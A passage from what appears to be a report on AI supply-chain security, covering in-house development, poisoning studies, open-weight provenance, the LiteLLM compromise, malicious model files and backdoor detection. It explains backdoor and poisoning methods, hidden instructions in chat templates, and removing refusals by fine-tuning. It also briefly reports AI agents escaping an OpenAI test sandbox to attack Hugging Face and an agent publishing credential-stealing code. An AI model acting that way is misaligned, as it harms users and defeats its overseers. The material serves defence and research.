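| Behaviour changes after deployment | Continuous comparison with a reference copy, with a divergence threshold | Shall log (5.4.2-1); should analyse logs (5.4.2-2) and track performance (5.4.2-4) | Logging (Art. 12); monitoring by deployer (Art. 26) and provider (Art. 72) | Logs, dated reviews of them, alarm thresholds and the reasons for choosing them |
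| An attack succeeds despite the other measures | An alert, but no plan for recovery | Shall keep and test incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5); should be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | Measures to respond, resolve and control (Art. 15) | Record of a rehearsal, a saved version that staff have successfully restored |

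## Deciding what to develop in house

There are several steps between buying and building a model, though Taddeo and colleagues wrote of in-house development as something a supplier either does or doesn't do. An organisation can call a supplier's model over the internet, run downloaded weights on its own machines, train those weights further on its own examples (fine-tuning), or train a model from scratch on data it has collected. Each step reduces what outsiders control, and most give the organisation something new to protect.

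Training a small model from scratch is often feasible. A regression like the one for warfarin doses trains on a laptop in seconds, and a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like on a pump network may need only one good server. The hard part is getting enough data. Large language models cost far more to build, and most of the debate about in-house development is about them.

### From calling a model to training one

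A customer who uses a model run by its supplier needs no special hardware and few specialist staff. The customer also gets the best quality, because the leading American developers sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights. The price can be modest. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens (fragments of words) in a median run that cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, a company that had the model read a million tokens of security alerts every day would pay roughly $840 a year, though the true figure depends on how much the model writes as well as reads.

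The supplier of a hosted model sees everything the customer sends, and a breach at the supplier may expose that data. The supplier can also change the model suddenly, and the customer cannot examine the weights. A detector that depends on an outside connection stops working if an intruder cuts that connection, which is a good reason not to use one to protect a pump network.

Running downloaded weights solves those problems because the text stays on the organisation's machines, the version changes only when the organisation changes it, and the system works offline. But anything somebody planted during training comes with the file, and attackers can download the same weights and refine adversarial examples against them in private.

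The organisation now needs hardware and engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports figures from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That minimum is little guide to the cost of a large service. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and runs them on a US service provider's infrastructure. Such an arrangement keeps customers' messages away from the model's developer but leaves the risk of a cloud breach, which was the main concern in the 2019 article.

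Fine-tuning can be cheap. The House investigation cites an estimate of $4,400 for fine-tuning a leading Chinese model to refuse only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from roughly 95%. That work removed safeguards, but a legitimate change of behaviour on a similar scale might cost about as much in computing. Collecting good examples and employing people who can tell whether the model has improved will usually cost more. Fine-tuning can improve quality on the organisation's own task, but it does little for security. A backdoor in the original model may survive it, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found with a model that recognises street signs, and an attacker could also poison the organisation's own examples.

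Training from scratch avoids inheriting a model from someone else. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, takes about 2 × 10^22 operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost about $42,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Developers commonly increase the data in proportion to the number of weights, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size, and a model ten times larger would cost about $4.2 million. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed runs, and the smaller model would be much weaker than models that anyone can download for free. Renting chips also means relying on a cloud provider, so an organisation that wants to exclude outsiders has to buy its own.

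### How many attacks in-house work rules out

Taddeo and colleagues claimed that in-house development would rule out many attacks over internet connections. The table shows whether that claim holds for each option, assuming the organisation uses its own machines for everything except calling a supplier's model. "Open" means an attacker can still try the route.

| Attack route | Call a supplier's model | Run downloaded weights | Fine-tune them | Train from scratch |
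|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breach at the supplier exposes the organisation's text | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Someone at the supplier changes the model in use | Open | Closed until the next download | Closed until the next download | Closed |
| The original developer plants a backdoor | Open | Open | Open, perhaps weakened | Closed, except to insiders |
| Strangers poison public training data | Open | Open | Open | Open if the data include public text |
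| Someone poisons the organisation's own data | Does not arise | Does not arise | Open | Open |
| An intruder steals the weights from the organisation | Does not arise | Little to gain, since they are public | Open | Open |
| Compromised software packages or chips | Open, at the supplier | Open | Open | Open |
| Adversarial examples | Open, through queries | Open, and the attacker has the weights | Open, and the attacker has similar weights | Open, through queries |
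| Prompt injection, for language models | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Training a model from scratch prevents attacks that come through a model supplier, but not attacks that use crafted inputs, and it exposes the organisation's data and weights to attack. The claim that it prevents many attacks is therefore somewhat overstated. However, a backdoor inserted by an outside trainer is among the hardest attacks to find by testing, so ruling it out is valuable to an organisation that expects a patient and well-funded attacker.

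The claim also depends on what counts as in-house. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship proprietary model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer following the 2019 requirement could easily have accepted Composer 2 as the supplier's own work. The buyer has to ask both who sells the product and which weights the supplier started from.

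Collecting data in-house raises a similar problem, because the organisation that collects the data may not control who produces them. The water company's detector learns from traffic on the company's own network, so an intruder who can send traffic over that network can add records to the training data.

### Poisoned documents in public text

Training a language model from scratch requires far more text than one organisation can write, and most of it comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison the model. If so, poisoning would become harder as training sets grew, because even 0.1% of a very large collection is more than most attackers could produce.

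Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

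A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model learned to write gibberish after the trigger but still wrote normally without it. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ), so random text scores higher than fluent text. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

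With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, probably because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

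The pattern also held for other backdoors. The team trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a customer with no access to the weights can still poison a model by uploading poisoned examples.

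Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and leave open whether a complicated one, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the web text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and earlier studies disagree on this. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how quickly depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The largest model they tested was small by the standards of commercial developers. The figure of 250 is best read as evidence that dilution does not protect a model, and a different backdoor could have a different threshold.

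Even so, anyone training on web data should not treat the size of the collection as a defence. Getting 250 documents onto the web takes little effort, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Finding those documents afterwards is much harder. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents, or roughly 620,000 for each poisoned one. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise about 155,000 false alarms to find at most 250 real cases. Filters can easily remove random gibberish, but an attacker could write fluent text instead.

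The success of the warfarin attacks, by contrast, depended on the percentage of training records that were fake. A linear regression has a handful of weights that every record influences, so more clean records dilute the fake ones. A large neural network can learn a rare rule without changing how it handles anything else. An organisation that trains a small model on records it controls can therefore gain a good deal by doing the work in-house. One that trains a language model on web text is as exposed to poisoned data as the big developers are, and probably has fewer people to clean it.

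### The argument over open weights

Since few organisations can train a good language model, the choice is usually between calling a closed model and running an open one. Open weights give an organisation control, because it can keep one version for years, test it as often as it likes, study its internal activity and retrain it. Critics acknowledge some of these advantages. In a July 2026 letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two committee chairmen recognised that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

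Refusing Chinese models means giving up some of the most downloaded and highest-ranked open-weight models. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

The main objection to them concerns their origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee, warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing where it came from. Composer 2 is an example. The origin of some of the training data is also unclear. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of training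 on billions of tokens that they extracted from American models in breach of the terms of use. The advisory does not show that the resulting models contain backdoors, but it does suggest that buyers should not expect a full account of the training data.

The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Their report cites independent researchers who found that some of these models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This resembles a backdoor with a broad trigger, but the finding does not establish whether the behavior was deliberate or an accident of training. In either case, a buyer who tested the model only on routine programming tasks would have missed it.

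The report's comparison with Huawei is less convincing. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the warning that removing Chinese models would also take years and cost billions. But DoorDash told the same investigation that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Dependence can still become expensive, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The report also recommends barring these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress agreed, an American water company with a Chinese model in its detector would have to replace it, so the company should build the detector so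 that engineers can swap the model.

A model's country of origin does not determine whether it is safe. An American developer that trains on web text is also exposed to documents poisoned by strangers, and a closed model's origins are at least as hard to examine as an open model's. The ability to inspect open weights is a real but modest advantage, because no available check on downloaded models can certify that a large network has no backdoor.

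### Whose network is harder to breach

Moving a model in-house also moves it from the supplier's network to the organisation's own, which helps only if the organisation's network is harder to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives many organisations reason to doubt that theirs is. The two OpenAI models, working without human help, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the notable result was still a model's first success against a small, weakly defended network.

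The simulated company did sensitive commercial research. AISI built its network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Zorz gives the median time as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which cost $429 a run.

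Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, the latest software updates were missing, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In other ways the network was probably harder to enter than a real one, since it had no careless users or forgotten old machines.

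AISI did not compare in-house networks with suppliers' networks, and suppliers face the same attackers. But a hardened network on the organisation's own premises is close to what the 2019 article recommended, and the one AISI studied was breached for a few hundred dollars while unmonitored. An organisation that plans to bring a valuable model in-house should be able to say who would notice an intruder outside working hours.

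Organisations with poorly run networks are most at risk. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that AI progress changes the risks for every organisation. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the increase hurt organisations that neglected basic security. Larger institutions have suffered too. The House Homeland Security Committee describes how an attacker, reportedly using an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model, breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in autumn 2026.

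Suppliers can be attacked too. In a post about its models' hacking abilities, OpenAI mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a site where many organisations download open weights. A large supplier can usually afford a security team that works through the night, which a small customer cannot. But a large supplier also attracts more attackers, and one breach may affect all its customers.

### A decision rule and two cases

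A sensible rule is to start with a bought system and move more of the work in house only if doing so closes a route that an attacker in the threat model would plausibly use, the organisation can defend whatever the move exposes, and the resulting model still works on cases held back from training. If any of these conditions fails, the money is better spent on checking the supplier and limiting what the system may do. The rule applies separately to data, weights and hosting, so an organisation might keep its data in house and buy the rest.

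A defence agency, for example, might want an intrusion detector for a classified network and a language model to help analysts read reports. Its likely attackers include foreign intelligence services, which could plant a backdoor years before using it. The agency has isolated networks and people to watch them. It should train the detector from scratch on its own traffic, after checking that traffic for signs of earlier intrusions. It could not build a language model as good as those on the market, so it should obtain weights from a supplier it can vet, run them on isolated machines and fine-tune them on its own documents.

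That falls short of the full in-house development that Taddeo and colleagues wanted for defence, as does official American practice. The US Department of Defense's (DoD, 2025) *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* warns of poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products, yet it allows outside suppliers and cloud computing. It tells defence organisations to put security standards in their contracts and to hold internal and external suppliers to the same standards as themselves, so in-house teams are not exempt. The guide mentions isolating the training environment as an option, and calls for testing under realistic attack even where the supply chain seems sound. Its list of essential roles includes data scientists, privacy officers, security teams, model developers and lawyers.

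By contrast, if a small hospital with four IT staff wants software that flags suspicious logins and a language model that drafts discharge letters, it should buy the software and call a supplier's model. Its most likely attackers are criminals who want a ransom, and they can use stolen passwords and unpatched machines instead of poisoning a training set. In-house development would prevent attacks that these criminals rarely need, and would add equipment to a network that nobody monitors at night.

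Its main remaining problem is that patients' details would leave the hospital. The hospital can remove names before sending the text, and the contract can forbid the supplier to keep it. If the law or hospital policy forbids even that, a specialist host could run downloaded weights for the hospital under a contract that keeps the data away from the model's developer. The hospital should still keep in-house a set of past cases with known correct answers, so that staff can test the model whenever the supplier changes it, and a way to write discharge letters when the connection fails.

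## Checking models, data and software from outside

The hospital and the defence agency would both use models and software made by others. ETSI's standard requires due diligence on such components but leaves the choice of checks open. A sensible order is to list all the outside components, establish where each one came from, confirm that the files are the ones the developer released, scan them, load them on an isolated machine, and test the whole system before using it.

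| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The organisation knows which outside parts it uses | Whether any of them is harmful |
| Source and provenance | A known developer made the part from stated materials | Whether the record is true and complete |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the developer described | Whether that file was sound |
| Signature | Someone with the developer's key approved this exact file | Whether that person was the developer, and whether the file is harmless |
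| File scan | The files contain no malicious code that the scanner recognises | New malware, and backdoors in the weights |
| Loading in isolation | The files did nothing suspicious while loading | Code that waits, and behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Fresh evaluation | The system works on the organisation's own cases | Backdoors whose trigger is not among those cases |

### Inventory and provenance

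A bill of materials lists a product's parts in a format that software can search. For ordinary software, it names each package and version. For AI, it also names each model and dataset, with its supplier, version and hash. If a model derives from another model, the list names that one too. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for this information. For the water company's intrusion detector, the list would include the original pretrained model, the traffic records the supplier used for fine-tuning, and the packages that run the fine-tuned model.

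A bill of materials, which lists a system's components, is most useful when news of an attack arrives. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official package of the French developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM, a company whose software connects programs to language models, could tell its users that they were unaffected because its code did not use Mistral's package. A company without such a list would have had to search its machines. But a bill of materials contains only what somebody declared. Composer 2's would have omitted its Chinese base model unless Anysphere had chosen to include it.

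Provenance records should state who collected each dataset, when and from where, and how it was then filtered. They make poisoning easier to repair, though they do not prevent it. If one of the 59 contributors to the pooled warfarin data turned out dishonest, a record of who supplied which rows would let the developer remove that contributor's rows and retrain. Web text is harder to trace. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of sources cannot reveal 250 poisoned documents among millions.

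A buyer should also confirm the publisher's identity. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing software. It was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, called that count "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its advisory but not in the later one. If the attackers did inflate it, they presumably expected people to treat popularity as a sign of safety.

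### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number computed from a file with a public formula. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, so the buyer can detect a change by computing the hash of the downloaded file and comparing it with the one the developer published. An attacker working by trial and error would need about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77, to make a harmful file with the same hash.

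The comparison is unreliable if the published hash sits beside the model on the same website, because someone who can replace the model can often replace the hash too. Hugging Face has been attacked, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. The attackers were AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. A buyer should therefore get the hash from somewhere other than the site hosting the model, such as the developer's own site or the contract.

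A digital signature links the hash to a key that only the developer should have. In RSA, the public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The developer chooses them so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, keeping only the remainder after division by n (written "mod n"), gives back the original number. To sign a file with hash h, the developer calculates s = h^d mod n. The buyer calculates s^e mod n and checks that the answer is h.

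Suppose n is 33, e is 3, d is 7 and the hash is 5. The signature is 14, because 5^7 is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. The buyer calculates 14^3, which is 2,744 and leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone altered the file and its hash became 6, the old signature would no longer match. Real systems pad the hash first and use values of n with more than 600 digits. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to calculate d from values that large.

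A model usually consists of many files. A model-signing tool hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list, so that users can detect changes to the settings as well as the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of one such tool in April 2025. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the developer's key approved those files. The signature would still be valid if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if an intruder had put a file through the developer's own signing process.

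### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

An intruder did that to LiteLLM in October 2026. Its open-source Python package lets a program call more than 100 language models in one format. It can also run as a gateway that stores an organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the attack, explains that a breach of one server therefore exposes all the keys. Wang (2026) reconstructed the events with Oliver Jensen, the company's director of security, in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

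On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub, a site that hosts source code. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the keys they needed to revoke, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask the attacker for a second proof of identity.

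The attacker then ran jobs on LiteLLM's build system to collect more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that these jobs ran at about 22:11 UTC the same day and that the attacker deleted the records minutes later. LiteLLM had eleven days to detect the intrusion before the malicious release.

On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release system take its source code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The attacker could not get the approval needed for this change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Normally, an authorised engineer has to start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office has to approve it. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish bug fixes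 faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway, though this might have attracted attention.

LiteLLM says its own system then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It reached PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages, at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Copies packaged for Docker, another way of distributing software, stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

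The malware stole credentials and ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads by Wiz, a cloud security firm owned by Google. Wiz has a commercial interest in such incidents, and Park notes that the count includes automated copies, so the number of infected machines was probably lower. Still, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the compromised version on a connected computer to assume that their credentials had been stolen.

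### The earlier attack in March

This was the second compromise of the package that year. In March, attackers stole a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process, and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. At the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced 68,000 downloads at most, so PyPI's figure is more plausible.

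LiteLLM responded by moving releases to a separate repository, replacing its long-lived PyPI token with short-lived credentials, and signing its Docker images. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* explained that these changes would let users verify that a release came from the company, even if someone had stolen its publishing credentials. This was a reasonable response to the March attack, in which the malicious files bypassed the release system, but in October the attacker was operating that system, so the signatures were genuine.

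Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key. Instead, the signing service issues a short-lived certificate to the release job and records its use in a public log. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the malicious release came from the real release job.

Reading the source code would not have helped either. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that LiteLLM's code on GitHub was clean throughout the March attack, and Park reports the same of the official source for the October version. A customer could have found the discrepancy by building the package from the public source and comparing it with the published file. That works reliably only if the same source always produces an identical file, which many projects do not guarantee.

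### The controls that would have stopped it

The table lists a control for each stage of the October attack. LiteLLM could have applied the first five controls, and its customers the last two.

| Stage | What the attacker gained | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May: LiteLLM publishes a key | A working key to the agent platform | Revoke every exposed key at once, and use keys that expire |
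| 10 October: the attacker enters the platform | The GitHub owner's token | Give the agents their own account, able only to propose changes |
| 10 October: the attacker runs jobs on the build system | Two engineers' tokens | Keep personal tokens out of the build system |
| 21 October: the attacker changes the source of releases | Control over what the system builds | Restrictions that no single account can switch off, including the owner's |
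| 21 October: the attacker approves the release | A signed malicious package | Approval from the physical device, enforced outside GitHub |
| 11:39 to 13:23 UTC: customers install it from PyPI | Code running on their machines | Fixed versions with hashes, and a waiting period for new releases |
| Afterwards: the malware sends out what it finds | The customers' keys | Let the server contact only the addresses it needs |

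The first of these would have taken the least effort, since revoking one key in May would have blocked this route altogether. The last would have worked because the malware sent the stolen data to a website that resembled LiteLLM's but that no gateway needed to contact.

PyPI recommends that developers use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package and makes the installer reject anything else. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched whatever version was newest. It also suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Either measure would have protected customers in both attacks, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours.

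Waiting to update delays security fixes, though some update tools make an exception for these. It also relies on somebody else finding the problem, as in March, when PyPI learned of the malware from 13 users' reports. Pinned versions still need maintenance. After the October attack, LiteLLM told customers to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier, but it was due to disclose a separate vulnerability on 27 October that would require them to update again.

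The in-house development that Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi proposed would have made little difference here. A supplier can train its own model on its own data and still install a package like LiteLLM to connect it to other software. To remove that risk, the supplier would have to write all its software itself, which hardly anyone does.

### Malicious files in model repositories

Downloaded models can carry ordinary malware as well as backdoors. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. The title overstates the number of victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download a file several times or never open it. The article also promotes Düzgün's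 own scanner.

All five were language models in the GGUF format, which is popular for running models on a personal computer. A GGUF file contains settings, a chat template and the weights. The template is a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The templates in these files added instructions that the user never saw. The two models in the largest campaign also had a malicious program stored after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software ignores.

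Checking the weights alone would therefore have revealed nothing. Düzgün's tool can produce a clean version of such a file without changing any weights. A scan has to cover everything in the download, including the template, the settings, any scripts and any data that the format does not account for.

The people behind the largest campaign uploaded the files first and changed the templates later, so that the models would ask users to run the hidden program. Anyone who inspected the original template and then downloaded the model again might have trusted a file they had never checked. An organisation should keep its own copy of the exact version it examined and repeat the checks whenever it updates.

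The reported number of malicious models depends heavily on what a scanner counts. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security firm that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. Düzgün's five malicious models amount to roughly one in 650,000. Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious, while Düzgün's covers only malicious models in one format. Neither figure measures how likely a careful buyer is to download malware, but Protect AI's shows that a security team will have many warnings to sort through.

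Chat templates are easier to review than weights because they are short and readable. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* surveyed the templates of GGUF models on Hugging Face for departures from common or inherited patterns. There were 156,838 GGUF models on the site in January 2026. An organisation can check a single model by comparing its template with the original developer's and asking for an explanation of any difference.

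### Safer formats and loading in isolation

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them, so opening a safetensors file runs no code. Its loader also rejects files that contain unexplained extra data, so it would have rejected the file with the program hidden after the weights. However, the chat template is usually stored in a separate file, so a model in safetensors format can still come with a harmful template.

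Some repositories also include Python code that the model needs to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security firm JFrog found in November. An AI agent published a supposed model that contained no weights, only code to steal credentials, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled the agent's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims. ThreatRoundup advises users to read any code that comes with a model before letting it run, and to use PyTorch 2.6 or later, which blocks harmful pickle files by default.

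These safeguards can fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in a Hugging Face software library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Nearly two months earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw with much the same effect. An organisation should therefore first load a repository on a machine that can be wiped afterwards. The machine should hold no passwords or keys that malware could steal, and it should have no access to the internet or the organisation's network, so that malware cannot send data out.

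Staff should record which files the model opens and which connections it attempts, since using a set of weights shouldn't involve searching for passwords. A test that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove that the files are harmless, because malicious code can stay inactive until a certain date or until it has an internet connection, so the production machine should also have as few permissions and connections as possible. The malware that JFrog found sent its data to Hugging Face itself, so a server allowed to download from the site should not be able to upload to it.

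### Fresh evaluation and the search for backdoors

The last check is to run the complete system on the organisation's own cases, with the exact files and settings it will use. The developer's published scores may describe a different version or template, so they are a poor substitute. The water company could replay recorded traffic, add staged intrusions, and compare the detector's alerts with the known answers. This would reveal a damaged, mislabelled or unsuitable model. It would miss a backdoor like the one in *BadNets* unless a test happened to contain the trigger.

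Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and testing a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. Detection methods therefore have to narrow the search by looking for traces that the poisoning left in the model.

Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, a scanner, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce text it has memorised. It then looks for phrases in that text that change the model's output and internal activity in ways typical of a trigger. Users don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, but they need access to the weights, so a customer who calls a hosted model cannot use the scanner. It also works best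 on backdoors that produce a fixed response. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code, different each time, would be harder to find.

Access to the training data helps as well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Unlike a dormant backdoor, the goal influenced the model's ordinary behaviour, so backdoors may be harder to find. The result is still a good reason to ask suppliers for their data records.

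*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. The trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input, so finding it without the private key is as hard as forging a signature. This proof covers testers who can only query the model. For testers who can also read the weights, the paper proves a similar result only for certain simple kinds of network. The work rules out any general guarantee from testing alone, but it does not show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable.

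A clean result from a backdoor scanner is therefore useful but cannot justify giving a model more permissions. The water company could ask its supplier to scan the original pretrained model and report how the scanner performed on models with known backdoors. If the company still feared a patient attacker, it could run a second detector built on a model from an unrelated source, since the same trigger would be unlikely to stop both detectors from raising an alert.

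## Training a model to withstand adversarial inputs

A model that passes every supply-chain check can still respond incorrectly to an input altered to fool it. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi wanted standards to require adversarial training, which addresses this problem while the model is learning. A program alters the training inputs so that the current model gets them wrong. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model handles the altered inputs better, and the program then alters inputs to fool the updated model.

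### The worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average error, or loss. In adversarial training, an imaginary attacker first changes each input within set limits, and what counts is the loss after the most harmful change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a min-max problem, which for n training cases is:

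min_w (1/n) Σ max_{δ ∈ S} L(w; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

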